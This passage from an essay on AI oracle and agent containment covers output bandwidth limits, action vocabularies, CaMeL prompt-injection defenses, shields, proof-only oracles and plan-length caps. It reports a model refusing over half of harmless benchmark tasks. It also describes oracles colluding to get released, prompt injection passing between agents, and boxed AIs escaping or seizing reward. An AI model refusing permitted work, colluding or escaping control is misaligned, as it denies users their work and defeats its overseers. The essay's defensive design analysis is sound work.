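An announcement can also make itself false. Levmore (2026) examines this possibility in *Capital Markets and Oracles* for an oracle with great influence on the market. Suppose buyers rush in before the week starts, and the named company then gains 2 points less than it would have. If the oracle names A, A gains only 3 percent and finishes behind B, but if it names B or C, A finishes first. No answer is correct, so the oracle can only pick the least wrong one.

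Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that the difficulty is that several answers may each remain true once announced, so something has to choose among them. Influence itself is not the problem, since people consult an oracle in order to be influenced. A short list of possible answers at least limits this choice. If m answers would each come true, the oracle has log₂ m bits of choice over what happens, which is one bit in the example with A and B.

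### Splitting one answer between two oracles

A list of safe messages may be too short to cover every possible answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine designers who trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so they need a 10-bit message. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle chooses from 32 messages that the designers consider safe, but together they can produce 32 × 32 = 1,024 messages, and nobody has shown that all of those are safe.

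Whether the split works depends on when the first oracle gets its reward. Suppose engineers want to find which of a machine's 1,024 parts has failed, and the parts sit in 32 cabinets of 32. The first oracle names a cabinet. The engineers test that cabinet, confirm the fault is inside, give the oracle its reward and shut it down. They ask the second oracle which part to replace only after the shutdown. The first oracle can't gain from anything the second one does, so its best strategy is to name the right cabinet.

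Now suppose the 1,024 answers are chemical compounds in arbitrary order. The first five bits of a compound's number don't describe anything a chemist could test. The designers therefore can't reward either oracle until both have answered, so both are still awaiting a reward when people read the combined message. If one of the 1,024 combinations would get the oracles released, each can supply its half, and both will collect far more reward than they would for an honest answer. They can do this without communicating if each can work out what the other will do.

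Asking for the halves in order also reduces the checking. Once the engineers have confirmed the cabinet, only 32 complete answers remain, and they can inspect those before asking the second question. They check 32 cabinets and 32 parts, or 64 items instead of 1,024. With the compounds, they would have to check all 1,024 combinations in advance, and if they could do that, they might as well put them all on one list.

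The same arithmetic applies to one oracle over time. At 5 bits a day, an oracle transmits 1,825 bits in a year, enough for about 228 characters of plain text. If the episode rule works, the oracle has no reason to spread a message across its answers. A designer who doubts the rule should count every answer from every related oracle toward a single total.

An answer can also carry more information than its nominal number of bits. A refusal to answer is one more possible message. If users can see in which second of a minute a yes or no arrives, there are 120 distinguishable messages instead of two, or nearly 7 bits instead of one. Releasing every answer at a fixed time removes the information carried by timing.

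### How much control a few bits can buy

The appeal of a narrow channel rests on a guess that little information gives little power. A theorem in control theory makes part of this guess precise. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, studied a controller that tries to make the state of a system more predictable. They measured unpredictability by entropy, so that a system with 32 equally likely states has 5 bits of it. A closed-loop controller observes the system before acting and an open-loop controller doesn't. Their Theorem 10 is

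ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open^max + I(X; C)

The left side is the entropy that the observing controller removes. On the right, ΔH_open^max is the most entropy that any controller could remove without observing, and I(X; C) is the information, in bits, that the controller's action C contains about the initial state X. Each bit the controller observes therefore raises the limit on how much entropy it can remove by at most one bit.

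*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* compares this to blocking noise. Earplugs reduce sound without any information about it, while noise-canceling headphones measure the incoming sound and produce its inverse. The theorem limits how much better the headphones can block noise than the best device that doesn't measure the sound.

With an oracle, the people who act on the answer are the controller. If everything they know about the situation comes from an answer of b bits, then I(X; C) is at most b, so they can create at most b bits more order than they could by acting blindly.

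The same article uses a game to show that the theorem limits the total reduction in entropy but allows one bit of information to account for much more of it than the others. A computer picks a 5-bit string at random and a player submits a guess. If the guess matches, the computer prints 00000, and otherwise it prints its own string. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible. With no information, the best guess leaves 4.94 bits of entropy. Seeing the first bit of the string lowers this to 4.85, and seeing two bits lowers it to 4.64. If the player sees four bits and always guesses 1 for the last, 2.83 bits of entropy remain. Seeing the fifth bit removes all 2.83, because the player can then always match the string.

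John Wentworth asked the related question of how much more optimization a system can achieve after it observes one extra bit. He measured optimization by how precisely a system can steer the outcome toward whatever goal it receives. By this measure, the gain has no upper limit, because information can open locks. Suppose a 30-bit password guards a machine that will copy a million bits of the user's choice into the world. Someone who guesses the password gets in about once in a billion tries, and so controls about a thousandth of a bit on average, while someone who knows it controls all million bits.

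This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, because their open-loop term is a maximum over every possible starting situation. In one of those situations the password is a fixed string, and a blind controller that always enters that string gets in. The term is therefore at least a million bits, and adding 30 bits to it gives a bound that is true but nearly useless.

dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, examined what such leverage requires, using a toy world made of a string of bits with reversible laws. The world has to contain the lock already, and the person with the password also has to know the rules that connect it to its effects. Written out in full, those rules take more bits than the password controls, but regular rules compress well, and "copy this whole block" is short. A commenter objected to crediting the password with so much. A switch that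 opens a hundred doors at once still chooses between only two outcomes, and most of the optimization came from whoever wired the doors together.

The commenter's accounting is reasonable, but it does little to reassure someone choosing a limit for an oracle, because people have already built many systems in which a short input triggers a large effect. The examples in dr s's post include bank passwords, safes and nuclear codes, and a board's vote on a large project works in the same way. An oracle doesn't need enough bandwidth to build such a system if its users connect its answer to an existing one.

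### Why one bit can be enough to do harm

Even a tight bound on control would not bound harm, because a single bit can decide whether a dangerous project goes ahead. Entropy measures how predictable an outcome is, not how good it is, and a city in ruins may be easier to predict than a busy one.

One contest entry proposed asking a low-bandwidth oracle whether to release an AI that its developers were already convinced was aligned. A reply pointed out that there is no obvious way to reward the oracle for judging this correctly, and warned, "Don't let it control you with a single bit." Both "yes" and "no" would pass a check for manipulative messages, since neither word can persuade anyone by itself. The danger comes from what the developers have promised to do in response. Whoever checks the list of allowed answers therefore has to check the action attached to each one, and ask whether that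 action would be tolerable if an enemy had chosen it.

That test can still miss harm caused by the oracle avoiding an answer. In "Consequentialist", one of the most general entries, people write a list of possible actions, carry out the one the oracle picks and reward the oracle according to how good the consequences were. Another commenter imagined that a hostile AI is about to appear and that one action on the list would stop it. If the hostile AI would give the oracle the highest possible reward after taking over, the oracle gets the most reward by recommending a different action. Every action on the list might be harmless in itself, but the oracle's choice would still do harm by steering people away from the action they needed, which they might have chosen if they hadn't asked.

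Bandwidth limits how strongly the oracle can select for a bad result. If a random choice from the list would lead to disaster with probability q, an oracle choosing among 2^b answers can raise that probability to at most 2^b × q, or to certainty if the product exceeds one. If q is one in a million, a 5-bit oracle can raise the probability of disaster to at most about one in 31,000. But the designer has to know q to calculate this limit, and q could be one half for the question about releasing an AI.

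### What people can still ask

The contest is the best record of what an oracle can still do under this limit. Armstrong required each entry to specify how long the episode lasts and how to calculate the reward by its end, and low-bandwidth entries also needed a list of possible answers. He rejected a series of questions, such as which direction of AI safety research is best, because they came without a list. A request for the meaning of "good" drew a similar objection, since people would need to define good before they could score the answer.

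In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, Armstrong (2020) split the low-bandwidth prize between two entrants. One of them, William_S, proposed using the oracle to criticize a plan for building an aligned AI. People list possible lines of criticism, the oracle picks one, and they pick another at random. They spend a fixed time thinking about both and reward the oracle if its choice proved more useful than the random one. The oracle only directs people's attention to a line of criticism, and they have to work out any flaw themselves.

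Wei Dai's winning entry uses an oracle to predict crime. The oracle gives a location on Earth and a type of place to search, such as a basement or a browser history, for evidence of the most serious crime under way or in preparation. Investigators search there, look more closely at anyone the evidence implicates, and reward the oracle according to how serious their findings are. Wei Dai noted that this could support a minimally intrusive police state.

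A grid of coordinates can generate that list, so nobody has to write it by hand. Dividing the Earth's land into squares 10 meters wide, with ten types of place in each, gives about 15 trillion answers, or 44 bits. No person could check them one by one, so the case for safety has to rest on the form they share, which is that each answer only tells investigators where to look.

Small changes in the format of an answer can greatly change its bandwidth. In an entry about natural disasters, the oracle chooses which neighborhoods to evacuate. Naming one of 100 neighborhoods takes fewer than 7 bits, but the entry allows any combination, which takes 100 bits. Another entrant asked the oracle to rank a million experiments. A program would choose three at random, and people would carry them out without knowing their ranks, so that nobody could try harder on the oracle's favorite. Independent experts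 would then rank the results. But the program also reveals the ten top-ranked experiments, and a choice of ten from a million carries about 178 bits, compared with 20 for a single experiment.

Waiting for the reward can be as restrictive as the list. One entry's question was which of several prison companies would reduce reoffending most over four years, with the reward calculated after eight. An oracle that handles one question per episode would sit idle until the reward was calculated.

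The main drawback is that the oracle can't propose anything new. If people haven't thought of an effective treatment, even a perfect oracle can only choose the best of the ineffective ones. When the list does contain good answers, a few bits can be very valuable. Suppose each of 32 projects has an independent 10 percent chance of success. A random choice succeeds 10 percent of the time, while an oracle that always identifies a successful project when there is one succeeds 97 percent of the time, using 5 bits.

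A longer list is more likely to include a rare good answer, and also a rare disastrous one. The table assumes that one candidate in a thousand is excellent and one in a million is disastrous, and that people need one minute to check each candidate.

| Bandwidth | Answers on the list | Chance of an excellent answer | Chance of a disastrous answer before checking | Time to check the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
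| 5 bits | 32 | 3% | 0.003% | 32 minutes |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 64% | 0.1% | 17 hours |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | nearly 100% | 65% | 17,500 hours |

If the checkers catch 99 percent of the disastrous answers, the 65 percent in the last row falls to about 1 percent. Under these assumptions 10 bits is a sensible choice, because the list probably contains something excellent and one person can check it in a few days. For a harder question, where only one candidate in a million is good, even the 20-bit list would contain no good candidate about a third of the time.

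## Restricting plans to approved actions or checkable proofs

An action vocabulary is a fixed list of actions from which a planner must build every plan. Chess programs, for example, can plan only with chess moves. An action vocabulary is more flexible than a list of complete answers, which is useful only if it already contains the solution, because the planner can combine actions in ways that nobody wrote down.

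### How to build an action vocabulary

The designer first lists every action a plan may contain, along with each action's preconditions (the facts that must hold before it can happen) and effects (the facts it changes). A separate program then goes through each plan in order and keeps track of these facts. It rejects the plan if a step is not on the list or if the step's preconditions don't hold at that point.

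A small vocabulary for responding to a break-in on a company's computer network might look like this:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Open a ticket | There is an alert | A ticket is open |
| Identify the computer | A ticket is open | Staff know which computer is affected |
| Get approval | A ticket is open | A manager has approved isolation |
| Isolate the computer | Staff know which computer is affected, and a manager has approved isolation | The computer is off the network |
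| Close the ticket | A ticket is open | No ticket is open |

The program would reject the plan "open a ticket, isolate the computer" at its second step, whatever its score. This makes the vocabulary a hard limit, but how well it works depends on the list of effects. If the affected computer also controls a hospital's ventilators and nobody listed that, the program will approve a plan that turns them off.

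With k approved actions, there are k^n possible plans of n steps, and choosing one takes n × log₂ k bits. Twenty actions give 8,000 three-step plans, or about 13 bits per plan. A person who spent one minute on each could read them all in 133 hours. Ten steps give about 10^13 plans, or 43 bits per plan, and reading them all would take almost 20 million years. Software that checked a million plans per second would finish in about four months, but it could look only for dangers that somebody had already described. At 15 steps, the software would need about a million years.

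Preconditions reduce the number of possible plans. If only five of the 20 actions are possible at any point, there are fewer than 10 million ten-step plans. The number grows if the planner must also choose what each action applies to. If each of the 20 actions can apply to any of 50 computers, the planner has 1,000 choices at every step and a billion possible three-step plans.

### Why safe actions don't guarantee a safe plan

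When there are too many plans to check, checking individual actions instead can miss harm that comes from combining them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that organizes files using two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Both seem harmless, but the assistant can use them together to find confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

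A plan can also be dangerous because of something it leaves out. A list of permitted actions can't express a requirement such as "close every ticket you open". Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, therefore check the plan as a whole. Their software converts it into a map of the states it can pass through, and a program called a model checker tests rules on every path through the map. One rule is

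AG(open ticket ⇒ AF(resolve ticket or escalate ticket))

AG means "at every point on every path" and AF means "eventually, on every path". Whenever the plan opens a ticket, it must later resolve the ticket or pass it to a specialist team.

To test the method, Nikolaou and colleagues wrote a safe plan for handling a security alert and seven unsafe versions, each of which broke one rule. Checking the whole plan caught all seven. A simplified check of each action separately caught only one, in which the plan blocked an internet address taken from untrusted text. They designed the unsafe plans to need a whole-plan check, so the result is little evidence of how often real plans go wrong in these ways. In a second test, they gave a language model requests that encouraged bad plans, such as a request to skip approval because time was short. The whole-plan check caught all four bad plans, and the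 other check caught none.

Even a rule about the whole plan can fail to serve its purpose. One of the seven rules is supposed to require human approval before the plan isolates a computer, but its formula requires only that the plan has already called the tool that requests it. A plan that sends the request and isolates the computer without waiting for an answer satisfies the formula. Such a plan is safe only if the tool itself stops the plan when a manager refuses.

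When a plan breaks a rule, the software sends the planner a description of the violation and prompts it for a corrected version, up to a set number of attempts. This saves some useful plans, but each retry gives the planner another chance to find a gap in the rules.

### What a single open-ended action does

An action is open-ended if the planner can fill in its content freely. Running code is the clearest example, because a program can do things that are not on the approved list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider giving the file assistant a full command line. The assistant could then handle every request, but any file it read might contain instructions that led it to run arbitrary code. Allowing only a few named commands may not solve this, because careless handling of their inputs can still let an attacker run other programs.

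Free text in approved actions is a less obvious risk. A message of 100 characters, using only lower-case letters and spaces, can carry about 475 bits, 11 times as much as the choice of a ten-step plan from 20 actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent with permission to send email, which can leak confidential data in a message that looks ordinary. A planner's messages can also ask people to do things, which extends its available actions to anything the recipients are willing to do. For example, "Email the building manager" may be an approved action, but the email might ask the manager to switch off the fire alarm.

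A designer can replace free text with a template. With 12 rooms and 365 dates, the template "Please prepare room ___ for ___" allows 4,380 messages, or about 12 bits. A person can judge them all by reading the template once. But the planner can no longer explain an unusual problem, which is often why people want to send a message.

### Shields for learning agents

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, dealt with dangerous combinations of actions before language-model agents existed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed a separate program called a shield, which designers compute before the agent starts learning. One version gives the agent a list of safe actions at every step. Another lets the agent choose and replaces only unsafe choices. Neither version depends on how the agent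 works or how well it has learned.

The shield has to check more than the next step. A car that moves three squares per turn and can slow down by one square per turn needs three squares to stop, because it moves two squares on the first turn and one on the second. If only two squares remain before a cliff, the next move keeps the car on the road, but the following one takes it over the edge. A shield that checked only the next move would let the car get into this position, where a crash is already unavoidable.

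Alshiekh and colleagues solve this by treating safety as a game between the agent and its environment. They compute the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield forbids only actions that could take the agent out of this set, so the agent keeps as much freedom as safety allows under the model used to compute the shield.

The main drawback of a shield is that it needs this model. The model can be coarse, but it must include everything the real environment might do, and a cautious model makes the shield block some safe actions. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) write in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most shields require designers to know how the environment behaves wherever safety is at stake, and that designers seldom do. Their shield needs only a range for the probability of each outcome. They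 proved that it permits exactly the policies that are safe in the worst case within those ranges.

A stronger learner can't get around such a shield within the model, but it can find places where the model is wrong. Engineers can estimate the ranges for a robot by running it many times, but nobody has comparable data for a planner whose actions affect markets or governments.

### Fixing the plan in advance

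Designers have also applied such restrictions to agents built on language models. In 2023, for example, Simon Willison proposed separating the model that plans and uses tools from the model that reads untrusted text. The main concern was prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in an email, file or web page that the agent will read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend making it impossible for untrusted text to trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it.

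Their strictest design is the action selector. A language model translates each request into one of a few fixed actions and never sees the results, so instructions hidden in those results can't affect it. A customer-service agent, for example, might only be able to show a customer's last order or open the password settings. But somebody has to anticipate every request, and the file assistant loses most of its ability to search for files by meaning.

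A looser design lets the model write a new plan for each request, as long as it finishes the plan before reading any outside data. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step, but it can change the email's contents.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines a fixed plan with Willison's separation of two models. One language model sees only the user's request and writes the plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. A second model reads untrusted text but can't use any tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office,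 banking and travel tasks, with comparable task performance.

This guarantee only protects against outsiders. If the planning model writes a dangerous plan, the interpreter will carry it out as long as the policy allows each call. CaMeL's more useful feature for preventing dangerous plans is that the complete plan exists before any of it runs, so people or software can inspect it first.

### What fixed plans cost

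*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks in systems where one agent delegates work to several specialists. It compared ordinary agents with agents that each ran CaMeL, using five language models. The tests included 112 industrial maintenance tasks, 97 office tasks and 949 attempted attacks on each model. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for ordinary agents first, then for CaMeL.

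| Model | Success on industrial tasks | Success on office tasks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% → 67.0% | 69.1% → 53.6% | 1.5% → 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% → 82.1% | 86.6% → 73.2% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% → 64.3% | 78.4% → 38.1% | 36.1% → 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% → 55.4% | 76.3% → 42.3% | 24.6% → 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% → 20.5% | 27.8% → 13.4% | 2.1% → 0% |

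Claude Fable 5 refused more than half of the harmless office tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looked like an attack. On the 45 tasks it did not refuse, its success rate fell from 91.1 to 84.4 percent.

The restriction lowered GPT-5.5's score on office tasks by 13 percentage points and brought no measurable gain in security, since none of the attacks worked on it even without the restriction. The restriction may still be useful, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to their target have succeeded against every frontier model tested in a large competition.

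Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. Sometimes a result showed that another step was needed, but the agent couldn't add it to the plan. In other cases a specialist couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, which the first agent used without noticing the change.

Stricter rules can make the tradeoff between security and task success much worse. *SPA* (2026) tested an agent that plans first, with and without rules against using untrusted data in sensitive tool calls. The rules eliminated the last four successful attacks, but task success fell from 53 to 29 percent because the rules stopped about half of all attempts. Nikolaou and colleagues ran 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, and both CaMeL and their own whole-plan check blocked 17 of them.

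Plans also get longer when the planner can't look at the results. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen. The planner has to prepare for pop-ups, missing buttons and programs that are already open. Their desktop plans average 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for AgentDojo plans. About half of each desktop plan never runs.

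These agents kept up to 57 percent of a frontier model's performance when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the figure was 28 percent. Anyone using the agent on real files would also be left with the effects of the failed attempts.

Branches in a plan also weaken the guarantee, because the data determines which branch the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. A plan with ten yes-or-no checks in a row can have 1,024 paths, and a reviewer who approves the plan approves all of them.

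### When restricted agents work together

The guarantee can also fail when one restricted agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a coordinator, an agent that reads a database and an agent that sends notifications, all running CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The coordinator put the summary, including that instruction, into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the details to that address.

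Every agent had followed its own plan, but the free text passed between them was a weak point because it made "ask another agent" an open-ended action. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that every such system with more than one agent and some untrusted data is vulnerable to at least one request of this kind.

To fix this, they send instructions and data separately and reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. None of the 949 attacks then worked on any of the five models. GPT-5.5's success rate on office tasks fell further, from 73.2 to 66.0 percent.

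### An oracle that only proves theorems

A formal proof is also a sequence of steps from a fixed vocabulary, since each step must apply a permitted rule to axioms or earlier results. But in a proof, correct steps do guarantee a correct whole. Every rule derives only true statements from true statements, so a longer proof is no less reliable than a shorter one.

Yudkowsky used this property in an imagined argument about oracles. A critic finds a flaw in one design after another, and a defender responds by restricting the oracle further. In the last design, people choose a theorem in advance and the oracle looks for a proof from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, a standard foundation for mathematics. A simple program checks the proof and prints 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. The proof is then burned along with the machine, because its text might contain a message that influences a reader.

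The critic agrees that this might be safe, but complains that the oracle is now useless for making the world safer. In the mathematics that Yudkowsky's institute does, the hard part is working out which theorem to prove. The critic guesses that such an oracle might have put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but the institute's own field only a week or a month. Letting the oracle suggest theorems would make it more useful, but would also give it a way to influence the design of future AI.

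If the checking program works, a hostile oracle can withhold a proof but can't get the program to accept a proof of something that doesn't follow from the axioms. An output of 1 is therefore strong evidence that the theorem follows from the axioms. An output of 0 might mean that the theorem is false, that it can't be proved from these axioms, that the oracle ran out of time, or that the oracle withheld the proof.

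No improvement to the oracle could make every 0 conclusive. *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know* explains that someone could ask such an oracle whether a given computer program provably stops. If the program does stop, a step-by-step record of its run is a proof, so an answer of "not provable" would mean that it runs forever. The oracle could then decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 is impossible.

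### What a proof checker certifies

A proof checker such as Lean verifies that a statement follows from certain axioms and definitions, but not that the statement means what people think it means. In a discussion archived by the Lean community (2025), a member of one AI-assisted project said that people had checked by hand that the critical statements matched the intended mathematics.

Anyone relying on a proof should also check which axioms it uses. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states the classification of finite simple groups in Lean without proving it, by adding an axiom that allows any proof to be skipped. This was deliberate, since the aim was to record only the statement, but with that axiom Lean would accept a false statement just as readily.

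The checker can have bugs, and a strong search may find them. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that made a nonsensical short proof look valid. The bug was outside Lean's kernel, the core that checks each step, and the list of axioms showed that the proof relied on an extra assumption. Using a second, independently written checker makes it harder for a single bug to let an invalid proof through.

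### A computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Dozens of copies of its model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses. According to Anthropic's technical report, the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library.

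Reading that proof at five seconds per line would take a person about nine working years, but someone who trusts the checker needs to read only the statement and the axioms. No other limit on outputs saves the reviewer as much work, and the saving doesn't shrink when the system that wrote the proof becomes more capable.

The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which van Doorn wrote in Lean, needs more careful reading than Fermat's. Simple groups are basic building blocks of the mathematics of symmetry, and the theorem lists all the finite ones. Scientific American reported in 2015 that the proof filled some 15,000 pages by more than 100 authors. The statement is short, but it depends on definitions of 26 exceptional groups. If one definition were wrong, Lean could certify a valid proof about the wrong group.

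In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, says that Claude's formal proof reveals nothing new about mathematics. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s. But writing proofs formally can also help with discoveries. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote many of its recent new results in Lean while it was still proving them, and that it seems to use the partial formal proofs to check its ideas.

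The Fermat project used a less strict format than Yudkowsky's. Anthropic published the whole proof with a written explanation, and Buzzard said that other mathematicians could build on it. A single bit would have established that the theorem was true but given them nothing to build on. Publishing the proof gives up the protection against hidden messages, although a reader who studies only the theorem's statement sees very little of what the AI wrote.

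### Why few practical plans can take this form

Some practical questions can be stated formally. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes automatic solvers that run a billion times a day in the security controls of Amazon's cloud storage. They accept only questions in a simple logical language, which makes them fast and predictable. They suit access rules because the rules already have an exact written form, as do questions such as whether a stranger can read a file.

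Proving that a plan for curing cancer would work requires a formal model of the human body, including how tumors respond to treatments that nobody has tried. Proving that the plan is safe also requires a formal definition of harm. Neither the model nor the definition exists. Even if they did, the proof would apply only to the model, and a strong search would favor treatments that succeed in the model only because the model is wrong. Letting the AI write both would save a lot of work, but people would then have to check them as carefully as they would have checked the plan.

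Asking for proof of one narrow property is more realistic. A hospital could require proof that a treatment schedule never gives a patient both drugs from any pair on a list of dangerous combinations. Software can check this for every patient and every branch of the schedule, no matter how the planner produced it. Doctors still have to decide which pairs belong on the list.

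## Capping the length and time horizon of a plan

An approved list controls which steps a plan may contain, but a designer may also want to keep the plan short, which can mean any of three limits. A length cap limits how much the planner may write. A duration cap limits how long people or machines may spend carrying out the plan. A scoring cap limits the period over which the planner counts the plan's results, so later results don't affect the score.

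A plan's length, the time it takes to carry out and the time until its results are known can vary independently. "Plant these 500 oaks along the river" takes one line to write and a week to carry out, but finding out whether it reduced flooding takes decades. A surgical plan might fill 40 pages, take three hours and succeed or fail within a month. Caps on all three quantities apply to the plan itself, unlike the optimization horizon, which concerns how many future rewards influence what a system learns in training.

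### Short plans can hand the work to someone else

A length cap is easy to enforce, since a separate program can count the steps and reject any plan with too many. It also saves reviewers time.

The count depends on the language of the plan, however. If someone adds one action to the vocabulary that stands for 20 old ones, a 200-step plan can shrink to ten steps without changing anything that happens. A standard result in the theory of description length limits this effect for general programming languages:

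L_A(p) ≤ L_B(p) + c

Here L_A(p) and L_B(p) are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of plan p in languages A and B, and c is the length of a program that translates B into A. The constant c is the same for every plan, so it hardly matters for a plan of a billion bits. But a cap low enough for a person to read the whole plan may well be smaller than c, and then which plans fit under the cap depends on the choice of language.

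Delegation is a more serious problem. Suppose 1,000 plans would achieve a hard goal. Of these, 950 spell out the work in 50 or more steps, and the other 50 take fewer than ten steps because they delegate the details to a program or a hired person. A plan chosen at random has a 5 percent chance of delegating. A ten-step cap removes all 950 detailed plans, so every remaining plan delegates. The designer wanted plans that people could check, but these plans leave out the details that need checking.

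The same problem came up in a discussion of Bensinger's random draw, which already gives shorter plans more weight. A commenter expected the successful plans to be little more than an instruction to run some unexplained program and obey its output. The program would create an extremely capable AI, which would do the damage. The commenter therefore found the argument nearly circular, and doubted that such a strange set of short programs was a good guide to AI in practice. Bensinger answered that the program only added a step to the explanation. He preferred to describe the sequence of actions as the danger, because people who picture a dangerous program may think they are safe as long as it controls no machines, and forget that they would be carrying out its plan themselves.

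The commenter's doubt about whether this applies in practice is reasonable for a planner with no length limit, since nobody builds planners by sampling short programs. Under a tight cap, sampling short programs becomes a more realistic model of the planner, because the cap rules out longer ones.

The cap is more reliable when combined with an action vocabulary that contains no open-ended actions, so that one step can't contain many others. Trying to count everything a plan causes is less reliable, because a 50-line program can download a model with billions of parameters, and nobody can count a contractor's future decisions in advance.

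The planner then has to write out its responses to whatever might happen. If each step has two possible results and each result needs a different next step, a plan that covers d steps in a row must contain 2^d − 1 steps. A cap of 100 steps allows only six in a row, because seven would take 127. Six steps are enough for a simple repair but not for a research project.

### Deadlines for carrying out a plan

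A duration cap can limit some of the delegation that a length cap misses. At the deadline, the operator can withdraw the plan's permissions and stop every program it started. This works only for things the operator controls, so it doesn't stop a copy of a program on someone else's computer or cancel a signed contract.

The amount of work done in an hour can also vary. METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If a plan starts 100 agents and each works five times as fast as a person, they do 500 hours of human work in one hour. A designer who wants to limit activity therefore needs to cap total computing time as well.

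Deadlines can make plans more drastic. Someone who wants to rid a warehouse of rats can set traps for several months or spread poison over a weekend, but a weekend deadline leaves only the poison. Slow methods give people time to notice a mistake and stop. It is therefore usually better to let permissions expire at the deadline, with an option to renew them, than to require the planner to reach its goal by then.

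### What happens after the scoring period

Under a scoring cap, the planner ranks each plan p by its expected results up to time T:

S_T(p) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

where r_t is the reward for what happens in period t. The planner neither seeks nor avoids anything later. Suppose one plan for running a reservoir earns 10 points a month but neglects the dam, which fails in month 13 at a cost of 1,000 points. Another earns 9 points a month and keeps the dam sound. Over 12 months the plans score 120 and 108, so the planner returns the one that ends in a flood. If maintenance happened to raise monthly earnings to 11 points, it would return the safe plan, again without taking the flood into account.

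This indifference helps prevent plans that gather power slowly. Suppose acquiring extra resources lowers the score by 20 points and takes six months, after which the resources add 5 points a month. The net gain over T months is 5(T − 6) − 20, which is positive only if T is more than 10. A planner with a nine-month scoring period therefore has no reason to acquire the resources. But a more capable planner might acquire them in one month, and it would come out ahead after five months. The scoring period may therefore need to be shorter for a more capable planner.

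The score can also depend on the distant future, even when the plan's time horizon is short. If a planner's score is a company's share price at the end of the month, the score depends on the profits that investors expect over decades. A score for how promising a research program looks has the same problem. For the cap to work, the designer has to score only what happens within the period and leave out forecasts of what happens later.

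In an early exchange on LessWrong, commenters discussed an AI whose goal covered only the next hour. People would give it a task and a small piece of memory for its answer. After 30 minutes, they would destroy everything in the machine except that memory. They would read the answer only after the hour was over, so the AI would gain nothing from their reaction.

The commenter who described this setup was very skeptical that anyone could rule out a malicious answer. The AI might also send out helpers that hid for an hour before taking over, although it would be hard to do this without predictably affecting the outside world during that hour. Another commenter, who found AI frightening for its indifference rather than malice, saw no reason for the AI to try this, because an AI that cared only about answering correctly within the hour would have no use for a later takeover.

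That is a good argument about motive, but an indifferent AI can still cause lasting damage. If copying itself onto outside computers would help it find an answer in time, its goal gives it no reason to delete the copies afterwards. If its goal is to get people to press a reward button, it might break out and seize the button within the hour. The setup therefore also penalized effects outside the box during that hour.

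### The boxed myopic agent

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) develops a similar idea into a design called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) and proves theorems about it. "Myopic" here means that the agent maximizes reward only for the current episode, which can contain many steps.

1. An operator enters a sealed room with the computer, and the door locks.
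2. The agent prints text on a screen. The operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1.
3. The agent chooses its text to maximize total reward for this episode.
4. When the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends and any remaining steps get a reward of 0. Only then does the door open.
5. The next episode begins when an operator returns and starts it.

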